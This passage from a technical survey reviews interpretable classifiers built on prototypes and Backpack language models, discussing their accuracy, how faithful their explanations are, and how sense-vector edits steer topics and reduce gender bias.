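$$\text{Clst} = \frac1n\sum_i \min_{j\,\in\,\text{own class}} \lVert z_i-p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac1n\sum_i \min_{j\,\in\,\text{other classes}} \lVert z_i-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

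The clustering term pulls each example towards the nearest prototype of its own class. The separation term pushes it away from the nearest prototype of any other class. (ProtoPNet also takes the minimum over the cells of the grid.)

At this point a prototype is only a point in the encoder's space, with no picture attached. The second stage, *projection*, moves it onto the nearest vector from a training example of the same class:

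$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\,\in\,\text{training vectors of the class}} \lVert z-p_j\rVert .$$

The prototype is now the vector of a known patch in a photograph, and a reader can look at that patch. The third stage refits only the class scores, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 scores towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on arguments of the form "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

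Moving the prototypes could make the predictions worse. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot change a correct prediction if the model is confident enough, the prototypes move only a short way, and some other conditions hold. But the guarantee is loose. With ten prototypes per class, it applies only if the top class's logit is at least about 14 higher than any other, even when the prototypes barely move.

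Accuracy held up fairly well. Across six encoders, ProtoPNet scored between 2.9 percentage points above and 3.5 points below the same network without prototypes.

### One prototype per sentence

A document is harder to divide into natural parts than a photograph, which has parts such as heads and wings. ProSeNet, an early text model from 2019, used prototypes for whole texts and added up the similarities. In *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory*, Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) object that it is hard for a person to judge whether one review resembles another, because a ten-sentence review may praise the food, complain about the waiter and end on the price. ProSeNet also needs hundreds of prototypes.

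Hong and colleagues' model, ProtoryNet, encodes each sentence separately and matches it to its nearest prototype. It starts with 200 prototypes. After training, the researchers delete those that few sentences match and retrain the later layers. Between 7 and 23 prototypes remain, depending on the dataset, with no loss of accuracy. The 15 for Yelp restaurant reviews fit on half a page and range from "I love this place" to "Food was terrible".

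ProtoryNet passes the similarities in sequence to an LSTM, a network that processes its input one step at a time, instead of adding them up. The LSTM's output determines the prediction. The sentiment score shown beside each prototype is the model's output for that prototype alone, not the prototype's contribution to the review's prediction.

Hong and colleagues replaced the LSTM with logistic regression on the sentiment scores of a review's first ten sentences, which is a true sum. Accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points over six datasets. This probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by summing, because the regression gets only one number per sentence. Still, sentence order seems to carry information that a simple sum captures poorly.

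A survey of 111 people, 42 of whom had no technical background, tested the explanations. Participants saw a sentence and either picked the prototype that suited it best, from the model's choice and two random ones, or answered "none of the above". They agreed with ProtoryNet more often than with ProSeNet. This directly tests whether the matches make sense to people, but the random alternatives make the test easy. Participants also looked for the bad match behind three wrong predictions. Technical users did this better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet, but the difference was not significant for other users.

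### A thousand prototypes on a standard encoder

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) keeps the exact sum. It takes a pretrained encoder (BERT, RoBERTa or BART), averages its token vectors with learned attention weights, and compares the result with up to 1,400 prototypes. Its losses differ from ProtoPNet's. The clustering term pulls each text and the $K$ *farthest* prototypes of its class together, and the separation term pushes away the $K$ nearest prototypes of other classes. As the paper describes it, projection gives each prototype the text of the nearest training example but does not change the prototype's vector, so the text labels a prototype that may be some distance from it.

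Each cell below gives the accuracy of proto-lm, then that of the plain fine-tuned encoder. SST-2 and IMDb consist of film reviews. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI and RTE it is to decide whether one statement follows from another.

| Encoder | SST-2 | IMDb | QNLI | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 93.6 / 93.2 | 91.5 / 91.3 | 90.5 / 90.2 | 84.0 / 84.6 | 68.1 / 66.4 |
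| RoBERTa-large | 96.5 / 96.4 | 95.8 / 95.6 | 94.6 / 94.7 | 90.1 / 90.2 | 88.6 / 86.6 |
| BART-large | 97.0 / 96.6 | not tested | 94.2 / 94.9 | 89.3 / 90.2 | 89.2 / 87.0 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that making proto-lm interpretable does not reduce its accuracy. That is about right on these tasks, though they tuned proto-lm for each task and took most of the encoders' scores from earlier papers. In a further test on cancer abstracts, proto-lm scored 2.3 points below one biomedical encoder.

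One of two tests of the explanations adapted the comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics by deleting prototypes instead of words. Removing the most similar prototypes lowered the predicted class's logit substantially, while removing the least similar ones changed it little. This result was likely from the start because the logit is a sum, and removing large terms tends to change a sum more than removing small ones. The test therefore confirms the last layer's arithmetic but does not examine the encoder.

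Second, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to guess what the model had predicted.

| Explanation shown | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |

Three workers judged 50 examples per task, so the lead over LIME amounts to about four judgments on SST-2 and two or three on QNLI. The random prototypes are also a strange baseline, because both tasks have two classes and 42.3% is below chance. The wrong examples seem to have misled people who could have guessed well from the review alone. The model is right about 97% of the time on SST-2, so anyone who judges the review correctly will usually match the model without knowing how it works.

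### Matching phrases inside a sentence

*Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) introduces ProtoLens, which finds a separate stretch of text for each prototype, since even a single sentence can mix praise and complaint. ProtoLens slides a window of about five words along the review and measures how similar each piece is to the prototype. A small network uses these measurements to set the position and width of the stretch, and the encoder then processes only the selected words. Logistic regression on the resulting similarities gives the prediction, so the output is again a sum.

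In one positive film review, the phrase "highly entertaining flick" matched a prototype for entertaining films with a similarity of 0.708. The prototype's class score was 0.985, so the match added about 0.70 (0.708 × 0.985) towards "positive". A phrase about great actors added 0.68, and one about comedy added 0.14.

ProtoLens ties prototypes to the data more loosely than ProtoPNet does. During training, it repeatedly moves each prototype towards the average of the three nearest sentences in a pool of typical sentences. Each prototype therefore represents a blend of three sentences and may not match any of them exactly.

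| Dataset | Bag of words | ProtoryNet (fine-tuned) | DistilBERT | ProtoLens | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.7 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 90.3 | 84.6 |
| Amazon | 83.0 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Yelp | 90.8 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Hotels | 90.5 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
| Steam games | 84.4 | 92.4 | 95.5 | 93.1 | 91.3 |

The first three columns of accuracies come from Hong and colleagues and the last two from Wei and Zhu. ProtoLens beats MPNet, an ordinary transformer, on all five datasets, but this is weak evidence for Wei and Zhu's claim that it outperforms models that aren't interpretable. Their MPNet does worse on IMDb than a bag of words (a linear model that ignores word order), which suggests that its training went wrong. Their scores for the older models match those of Hong and colleagues to the third decimal, but Wei and Zhu use the weaker version of ProtoryNet,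 whose encoder was not fine-tuned, and leave out DistilBERT. DistilBERT's published scores are higher than those of ProtoLens on every dataset, although the two teams may have split the data differently. Wei and Zhu's evidence for the quality of the explanations is mainly worked examples.

### When "similar" means something else to the encoder

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models for images, gives three reasons people call ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the encoder learned.

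Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turn this into a testable condition. For the explanation to work, two patches should be similar for the network exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs and showed that the condition fails in both directions.

Their first experiment made the network match things that look nothing alike. They took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head, then searched for faint noise, at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, that would move the match somewhere else. In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The network still classified the species correctly, but its explanation no longer made sense. On 200 photographs, they moved at least one of the five strongest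 matches in 99.5% of cases with one encoder and 93.0% with another.

Tiny, carefully chosen noise can break almost any image network, and Hoffmann and colleagues grant that this result is "not overly surprising". The attack also does not carry over directly to text, because nobody can change a word by an imperceptible amount.

Their second experiment involved no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves traces people barely notice, to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained on the mixture. With one encoder, accuracy was 80.2% when the test photographs had the same compression and 44.8% when they had none, because the network had learned to use the traces. But its explanations for compressed photographs showed sensible matches between parts of birds, with no sign that compression mattered. When they fed in the uncompressed version of the same photograph,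 the similarity to the top prototype fell sharply.

A text classifier could easily match a review to a prototype for a reason that readers miss. Suppose most of the positive reviews in a training set come from one website, most of the negative ones come from another, and the two sites punctuate differently. A new review might then match a positive prototype because of its punctuation. A reader who compared the two texts would notice that both praise the acting and assume that this was why they matched.

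The published examples contain some odd matches too. ProtoryNet paired "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" with a prototype about spending that kind of money somewhere with good service. Both are about price, but the prototype is negative, with a sentiment score of 0.028 out of 1. ProtoLens matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype whose example sentences include one about giving up halfway through.

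Fine-tuning can also make the prototypes less informative, because the clustering loss trains the encoder to place texts of the same class near the same prototypes. Hong and colleagues observe that a fine-tuned ProtoryNet needs few prototypes because training can move the sentences towards them. In one of Xie and colleagues' experiments on IMDb, the loss acted on half of the 700 prototypes in the correct class for every text. If this goes far enough, "similar to the positive prototypes" means little more than "the encoder has classified this as positive", and the list of examples only illustrates a decision the encoder has already made. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their model is only as interpretable as the underlying language model.

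In some newer work, the network learns how to measure similarity. Wen (2025), in *Language Model Meets Prototypes*, describes a text classifier that replaces the fixed distance formula with learned attention between the text and the prototypes. Wen reports accuracy at most 0.3% below that of ordinary encoders. But the similarity function then becomes another learned component that a reader has to trust.

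### Attempts at a repair

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix both problems by changing the training data. Training on noisy images cut the success rate of their noise attack from 99.5% to 34.0% with one encoder, but it also cut accuracy on clean photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. Compressing randomly chosen training images, regardless of species, worked better. Accuracy was then about the same on compressed and uncompressed images, and the similarities shifted less, though still somewhat. This remedy is easy to apply, but only to a shortcut that people already suspect.

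*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second explanation, computed after training, of what each prototype responds to. This may well help a reader, but it relies on the kind of post-hoc method that prototypes were supposed to replace.

*COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the encoder to a B-cos network, in which every internal feature splits exactly into contributions from the pixels. COMiX first takes a provisional class from the nearest training image and picks the features most informative about that class. For each feature, it then finds the training images with the closest values, and it chooses the final class by a vote of their labels. In one case, seven images of Bombay cats outvoted one of a boxer dog. Each match comes with two heat maps showing which pixels produced the feature in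 the new image and in the training image, so a reader could see if a head had been matched to a stomach.

COMiX predicts by majority vote instead of a weighted sum, and it is somewhat less accurate than the models without prototypes. On the bird photographs, it scored 74.1%, compared with 79.2% for the B-cos network alone and 79.6% for an ordinary transformer. On ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 image classes, the three models scored 74.3%, 77.8% and 78.9%, respectively.

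The evidence that COMiX's heat maps are more faithful than those of post-hoc methods is mixed. In a test that adds pixels in order of importance, where higher is better, COMiX scored 0.737 and the best of six post-hoc methods scored 0.495. In a test that removes pixels in the same order, where lower is better, COMiX scored 0.121, slightly worse than that method's 0.110. Sivaprasad and colleagues copied the post-hoc scores from another paper, so the differences in score may come partly from the networks used.

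Exact heat maps address part of Hoffmann's objection, since they show where a match comes from but not which property of those pixels produced it. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, including the bird's head, so when a map highlights the head in both pictures, the match could come from either the plumage or the compression. A B-cos encoder under a prototype layer could show which words brought a review close to a prototype, but COMiX handles only images.

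## Backpack language models: several fixed vectors per word

A language model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, while a prototype classifier has only a few classes, and the right token can depend on anything earlier in the text. Aug-Linear's dictionary is too rigid for this because it gives each phrase one fixed number. Hewitt and colleagues expect any additive model whose weights ignore context to be too limited for language modelling.

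The Backpack model keeps a dictionary but stores several fixed sense vectors for each word, and a transformer computes the weight of each vector in the sum. The name is a play on "bag of words", since a backpack is a more orderly kind of bag and the model's weights depend on word order.

### From words to a prediction

A Backpack has $k$ sense vectors for each token $x$ in its vocabulary. A small network, FF, computes them from the token's embedding $E_x$:

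$$\big(C_1(x),\dots,C_k(x)\big) = \mathrm{FF}(E_x).$$

The network's only input is the token, so the context can't affect the sense vectors. In the largest model, learning each vector separately would take about 618 million parameters (50,257 tokens × 16 senses × 768 numbers per vector), while the network needs about 46 million. After training, developers can compute all the vectors once and store them in a table.

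The weights come from an ordinary transformer, which turns the text into hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_n$. For each sense $s$, one more attention step compares position $i$, after which the model has to predict the next token, with every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$\alpha_{sij} = \frac{\exp\big((Q_s h_i)^\top (K_s h_j)\big)}{\sum_{j'=1}^{i}\exp\big((Q_s h_i)^\top (K_s h_{j'})\big)} .$$

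Here $Q_s$ and $K_s$ are learned matrices. The weights are never negative, and for each sense they sum to 1 over the positions. The model then adds up the weighted sense vectors and computes the logits:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\alpha_{sij}\,C_s(x_j), \qquad \ell_y = o_i^\top E_y = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\alpha_{sij}\;C_s(x_j)^\top E_y .$$

The transformer's hidden states affect the prediction only through the weights. The number $C_s(x_j)^\top E_y$ is a fixed score for how strongly sense $s$ of the word $x_j$ favours the token $y$, and the context sets only the weight that multiplies it. Hewitt and colleagues call such a model *log-linear* because the parts add up in the logits.

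The softmax runs over positions, so sense 3 of one word shares a total weight of 1 with sense 3 of the other words in the text, not with the other senses of the same word. When the model has read only the first token, the softmax covers a single position, so every weight is 1 and the prediction comes from the plain sum of that token's senses.

### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a Backpack has two senses per word and the text so far is "river bank". Sense 1 favours words that often come next, and sense 2 favours words on the same topic. The table uses invented numbers to compare two possible continuations.

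| Sense vector | Score for "flooded" | Score for "loan" | Weight | Adds to "flooded" | Adds to "loan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river", sense 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| "bank", sense 1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.00 | +2.40 |
| "river", sense 2 | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0.9 | +2.70 | −1.80 |
| "bank", sense 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Total | | | | 3.15 | 0.60 |

"Flooded" gets 93% of the two words' combined probability. Sense 1 of "bank" favours "loan" with a score of 3.0 in every text. Here the other contributions outweigh it, mainly sense 2 of "river", without which the share of "flooded" would be 12%.

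Subtracting a word's contributions is different from deleting the word. If we subtract both "river" contributions, the share of "flooded" falls to 7%. If we delete "river" from the text, the transformer computes new weights. "Bank" is then the only word left, so all its weights are 1, and the share falls to 1%. We can calculate the 7% exactly from the sum, but we have to run the model again to find the 1%.

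Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, tested the sums of a trained Backpack with 70 million parameters. At each of 300 positions, they removed the ten largest contributions to the correct token's logit, one at a time. The logit changed by the expected amount every time, as it must when the model is a sum. When they removed all ten together, the correct token's probability fell by a factor of about 33 (geometric mean), while removing ten random contributions changed it by about 1%. Being able to focus on the largest contributions is useful because a sum with 16 senses and 512 positions has 8,192 terms, too many for anyone to read. But with only the top ten contributions left, the probability was still about four times lower than with the full sum.

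### Two older models that are Backpacks

Hewitt and colleagues show that two well-known models are special cases of their design. One is the bag-of-words version of word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors. To predict a missing word, the model averages the vectors of the $n$ surrounding words and passes the average through a linear map and softmax. The model is a Backpack with one sense per word, $C_1(x) = v_x$, and every weight equal to $1/n$.

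The other is a single layer of attention. Each attention head multiplies every word's embedding by fixed matrices, then adds up the results with weights that depend on the context:

$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_s \alpha_{sij}\, O_s V_s\, E_{x_j}.$$

Setting $C_s(x) = O_sV_s\,E_x$ makes this a Backpack with one sense per head. A full transformer isn't a Backpack, because its later layers work on vectors that already mix several words, and it applies nonlinear networks between the attention steps.

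Skianis and colleagues read sense vectors out of the attention heads of an ordinary transformer with about 70 million parameters. The sum of these vectors missed most of the model's output, with a relative error of 0.85. The vectors also matched people's judgments of word similarity less well than a trained Backpack's senses did, even though there were seven times as many vectors as senses.

### Training results

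Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes, each with 16 senses per word. They compared each Backpack with a plain transformer the same size as the one that computes its weights. They trained every model on 52 billion tokens, about five passes through OpenWebText, a public recreation of the web-page dataset used to train OpenAI's GPT-2.

| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Wikitext perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
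|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 110 | 24.7% | 71.5 | 75.6% |
| Transformer Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 201 | 21.3% | 79.5 | 77.8% |
| Backpack Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 42.7 | 31.6% | 49.0 | 76.2% |
| Transformer Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 58.8 | 29.7% | 52.8 | 80.4% |
| Backpack Small | 170M | 20.1 | 26.5 | 37.5% | 40.9 | 76.3% |
| Transformer Small | 124M | 20.2 | 32.7 | 34.9% | 42.2 | 81.9% |

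LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when the clue is far back in the text. Wikitext consists of Wikipedia articles. BLiMP has pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

The smallest Backpack has a clear advantage on OpenWebText, but the advantage almost disappears at the largest size. On BLiMP the Backpacks barely improve with size while the transformers gain four points, so the transformers' lead grows from 2.2 to 5.6 points. Hewitt and colleagues call the mixed results curious and don't explain them. Experiments by Skianis and colleagues show a faint sign of the same weakness. They trained simple classifiers to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from each model's final vector. The classifier scored 84.4% with a Backpack and 85.9% with a transformer of about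 the same size. The sum may lose some grammatical information, but a difference of 1.5 points on one task is weak evidence.

The comparison also favours the Backpack, which has about 40% more parameters than the other model and takes about 1.4 times as long to process a text. Hewitt and colleagues say the interpretable parts require the extra parameters, and report that Backpacks need more training steps to converge. They trained only one model of each kind at the largest size.

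### Backpacks and transformers with equal numbers of parameters

A model could use the parameters in its sense vectors for more transformer layers instead. Skianis and colleagues compared the two designs on Wikipedia text, using models of about 70 million parameters. The 14-layer transformer reached a perplexity of 21.09, and the eight-layer Backpack reached 24.60, which is 17% higher. With 350 million parameters and training on OpenWebText, the transformer reached 18.02 and the Backpack 20.48, which is 14% higher.

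Most of this gap seems to come from the missing layers. An ordinary transformer with eight layers and 51 million parameters scored 23.38, so losing six layers accounts for 2.29 of the 3.51 points. Adding a nonlinear network after the Backpack's sum, which destroys the exact decomposition, improved perplexity by only 0.63, so predicting with a sum worsens predictions relatively little by itself.

In these experiments the Backpack was also worse than the eight-layer transformer, whereas Hewitt's Backpacks matched or beat the transformers inside them. The amount of training may explain the difference. The small models of Skianis and colleagues trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, a fortieth of what Hewitt and colleagues used, and Backpacks learn slowly. Skianis and colleagues also tested the 170M Backpack that Hewitt's team released and measured a perplexity of 19.6 on OpenWebText, close to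 the published 20.1. (Their own variant allows negative weights, which recovers 31% of the gap to the transformer at 70 million parameters.)

### The number of senses

Hewitt and colleagues also trained Mini-sized Backpacks with different numbers of senses, using a smaller sense network and half the usual number of training steps.

| Senses per word | Total parameters | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
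| 1 | 74.3M | 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.1 |

Going from one sense to four adds less than 2% to the model's size and lowers perplexity by more than nine points, so the improvement can't be mainly due to the extra parameters. With one sense per word, the output is always an average of one fixed vector per word in the text, whereas four senses let the model combine one aspect of a recent word with another aspect of an earlier one. The gains shrink after that. Going from 16 to 64 senses adds almost 20 million parameters and lowers perplexity by two points. Skianis and colleagues found the same pattern on Wikipedia text, with perplexities of 34.6, 30.4 and 28.0 for 4, 16 and 64 senses.

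The experiment also suggests why a word's senses differ from one another. If one sense vector were a combination of the others, the model would effectively have fewer senses and predict less well. Training therefore pushes the vectors apart, but it doesn't require the differences to be meaningful to people.

### What the senses encode

We can inspect a sense vector by calculating its score for every token in the vocabulary and listing the tokens that score highest. The model uses these same scores in every prediction, multiplied by the weight. Hewitt and colleagues found that the same sense number often has a similar role across many words, probably because one network computes the senses of all of them. They chose the labels in this table themselves.

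| Sense | Label | Examples of high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Relatedness | "tasty": culinary, delicious; "quickly": quick, fast |
| 3 | Next word piece | "pizza": cutter, maker; "interest": rate, groups |
| 14 | Objects of verbs | "build": bridges, wall, rapport; "appreciate": nuance, beauty |
| 7 | Associations of proper nouns | "Apple": macOS, Siri; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |

A word's sense vectors do not correspond one-to-one with its dictionary meanings. Different sense vectors for "science" favour "fiction", "replication", "religion", "settled" and "experiments", which all relate to one meaning of the word. One sense vector can also combine several dictionary meanings. In one of the Backpacks that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two sense vectors most specific to "rock" each favoured "punk" as well as geological words such as "shale" or "bedrock".

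Word-similarity tests give a more objective measure of what the vectors contain. People have rated how similar or related thousands of pairs of words are, and a set of word vectors scores well if its similarities rank the pairs in the same order. Hewitt and colleagues compared words by sense 12 alone, by sense 14 alone, and by the lowest similarity across all 16 senses. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings.

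| Word vectors | SimLex-999 (similarity) | SimVerb-3500 (verbs) | RG-65 (relatedness) | WordSim-353 (relatedness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| Transformer Small | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack Small, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack Small, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
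| Backpack Small, lowest of 16 | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialized single-vector method | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |

Sense 12 beats the vectors from GPT-J, a model 35 times larger, on three of the four tests. Sense 14, the verb-object sense, does best on verbs, which fits its label. The comparison with GPT-J covers only the vectors that each model stores for single words and ignores GPT-J's later layers, where most of its computation happens. The result therefore shows that a Backpack stores more of its information about words where people can inspect it, but not that it has more information about words overall.

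A list of top tokens is also a small sample, since every sense vector has a score for all 50,257 tokens and the model has about 800,000 sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues write that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but that they "believe no architecture is". They see the senses as tools whose usefulness depends on the goal, and they use them mainly to edit the model.

### Chinese characters and other languages

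Fixed vectors make sense when tokens are meaningful units, and English tokens are often whole words. Most Chinese words consist of several characters, and a word's meaning may be hard to infer from the meanings of its characters. In *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, Sun and Hewitt (2023) trained a Backpack in which every character is a token.

Sun and Hewitt's Backpack with 134 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a transformer with 104 million. At a smaller size, the Backpack was slightly better (16.25 against 16.66). On a test of predicting a missing word after a long passage, the larger models scored almost the same, 4.2% and 4.3%. The Backpack was harder to train, because low-quality batches of text could cause sudden large changes in the sense vectors. Sun and Hewitt attribute this to the lack of a normalization step after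 the weighted sum. Adding one would mean the logits were no longer a linear function of the senses, so they made training steadier by changing the sense network instead.

Some senses have recognizable roles here too. Sense 10 of the character for "sky" favours characters that complete a word, such as the second character of "Tianjin", while sense 12 favours related characters, such as those for "early" and "night".

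Sun and Hewitt asked how characters with fixed vectors can form words whose meaning isn't the sum of their characters. They hypothesized that the model always weights the characters of such a word in about the same proportions. To test this, they placed 326 words in several short prompts and measured how each sense's weight was divided among the characters. The proportions stayed within 10% of their average in 85% of cases for idioms, 70% for compound words and 61% for foreign loanwords. The model therefore seems to combine characters in fairly fixed proportions for many words, although short prompts are an easy test of stability.

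The averaged senses of a word's characters matched human similarity ratings better than the transformer's embeddings did (0.384 against 0.225 on one dataset and 0.426 against 0.334 on another). Vectors trained on whole words did much better than either, at 0.56 or more.

Examining individual senses does not always explain a prediction. The idiom 画蛇添足, literally "to draw a snake and add feet", means to spoil something by overdoing it. Given the first three characters, the model correctly predicted the fourth, "feet". But none of its sense vectors predicted this character when used alone, and none gave it an unusually high or low score. The prediction came from the sum of many small contributions, so a list of each sense's highest-scoring characters would not have helped anyone foresee it.

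Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, adapted an English Backpack to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish by training it to give a sentence and its translation similar combinations of senses. The adapted models beat an English GPT-2 fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same target-language data on every test. But their accuracies were between 51% and 55% on tasks with two options and about 30% on a task with four, so all these models were only a little better than guessing.

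### Larger Backpacks

Hewitt and colleagues could not say whether Backpacks would perform as well as transformers at larger sizes, and the question is still open. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released a larger Backpack, *levanter-backpack-1b* (2023), with 1.4 billion parameters, in the same month as the original paper. Its *Model Card for Levanter-Backpack-1.4B* describes about 8.6 days of training on OpenWebText and includes a loss curve but no test scores. There seems to be no published comparison between a Backpack and a transformer above the 350 million parameters that Skianis and colleagues tested. Later projects have mostly used small Backpacks. For example, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) used one to correct the much larger GPT-J.

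Converting an existing transformer into a large Backpack would take less compute than training one from scratch. Cruz and Aji (2026) tried this in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces* with SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, but it worked badly. The original had a perplexity of 25.1, while three converted versions had perplexities between 196 and 357. Even freezing the original transformer and training only the sense components gave a perplexity of 237.

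Cruz and Aji suggest that a mixture of 32 sense vectors is too small to hold the information in SmolLM2's hidden states. The 32 most important directions cover 85% of the variation in those states, and covering 95% takes 287. This can't be the whole explanation, because a Backpack adds up the senses of every word in the text, and even a 20-word prefix supplies 640 vectors. They acknowledge that they haven't proved conversion impossible.

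Their alternative leaves the original model intact and adds the weighted senses to its hidden state $B$:

$$H = B + g\sum_j\sum_s \alpha_{sj}\,C_s(x_j).$$

The number $g$ starts at zero, so the model initially predicts exactly as before. Training then adjusts $g$, the senses and their weights. The perplexity stayed at 25.1. The prediction is still an exact sum, but it now includes a large remainder, $B$, which was enough to make the original predictions without any senses.

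## Editing a Backpack through its sense vectors

After training, a Backpack's sense vectors amount to a large table, and anyone can overwrite an entry. Doing so leaves the weights as they were, because the transformer that computes them takes word embeddings as input, not sense vectors. Suppose we add a vector $\Delta$ to sense $s$ of the word at position $j$. When the model predicts the token after position $i$, the logit of each candidate $y$ changes by

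$$\alpha_{sij}\,\Delta^\top E_y .$$

The context sets only the non-negative weight $\alpha_{sij}$, so it can change the size of the edit's effect on the logits but not its direction.

For example, suppose one sense of "nurse" scores "she" 4 points above "he" (an invented number). Deleting this sense lowers the logit of "she" relative to "he" by 1.2 where the sense has weight 0.3, and by 0.2 where it has weight 0.05. The odds of "she" against "he" fall by a factor of 3.3 in the first context and 1.2 in the second. The deletion cannot raise these odds in any context. An ordinary transformer lacks this guarantee, because a change to one of its internal vectors passes through nonlinear layers that can weaken, strengthen or reverse it.

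The guarantee covers one prediction on a fixed text. If an edited model writes "he" where the original would have written "she", the transformer computes new weights from the changed text, so nobody can work out the rest of the paragraph from the sum alone. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an edit fully removes an association, since other senses may carry it too.

### Steering text towards a topic

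Hewitt and colleagues first used the senses to keep generated text on a topic, given a few words such as "arts" and "culture". They score every sense vector by how strongly it favours the topic words, compared with the token it favours most:

$$\frac{\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{topic}} C_s(x)^\top E_y}{\max_y\, C_s(x)^\top E_y}.$$

They then multiply the highest-scoring sense vectors by a factor above 1. As the model writes words that a sense vector favours, that vector's factor shrinks back towards 1, so that the text doesn't keep repeating the topic. The edit is blunt, since the strongest setting multiplies the top 40% of all sense vectors by 3 or more.

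They compared this with PPLM, an earlier method that steers an ordinary transformer. PPLM repeatedly adjusts the transformer's activations along the gradient that makes the topic words more likely, which makes it much slower. Each model generated 500 samples for each of 17 topics. They used a classifier built for tweets to check whether each sample was on topic, and a metric called MAUVE to measure how closely the samples as a whole resembled real web text (1 is best).

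| Model | On topic | MAUVE | Tokens taken from the topic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unmodified | 6.8% | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 0.81 | 2.6% |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 0.41 | 12.3% |
| Backpack, unmodified | 7.4% | 0.92 | 0.0% |
| Backpack, medium strength | 24.3% | 0.90 | 1.5% |
| Backpack, full strength | 35.3% | 0.83 | 3.5% |

Without steering, the Backpack's text scores slightly lower than the transformer's. With steering, it scores higher than PPLM's at similar levels of topic control, and the difference is large at the strongest settings, where about one in eight of PPLM's tokens is a topic word. PPLM can get more of its samples on topic, 40.8%, but its MAUVE score is then only 0.25. About two-thirds of the Backpack's samples were still off topic at full strength, even though the topic words were the names of the classifier's own categories.

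### Turning down a gendered sense

When Hewitt and colleagues inspected the senses of profession nouns, they found that sense 10 often favours the stereotypical pronoun. For "nurse" it gives "She" a score of 11.6 and "himself" −13.4, while for "developer" it gives "She" −15.3. They measured bias with 40 nouns in 13 short prompts, such as "My CEO said that", using the average of

$$\max\left(\frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})},\ \frac{p(\text{she})}{p(\text{he})}\right).$$

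An unbiased model would score 1. *Backpack Language Models* tried deleting sense 10 from every noun, and using five other prompts to tune how much of it to remove from each noun.

| Model | Edit | Bias ratio | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 7.02 | |
| Transformer | Remove the he–she direction from the noun's embedding | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer | Remove a tuned fraction of it | 7.02 | 0% |
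| Backpack | None | 4.34 | |
| Backpack | Remove sense 10 | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack | Remove a tuned fraction of it | 2.16 | 65% |

The percentages are reductions in the ratio's excess over 1. The Backpack's excess falls from 3.34 to 1.88, a 44% reduction, and then to 1.16, a 65% reduction in total. The ratio itself falls by 34% at the first step and by 50% in total.

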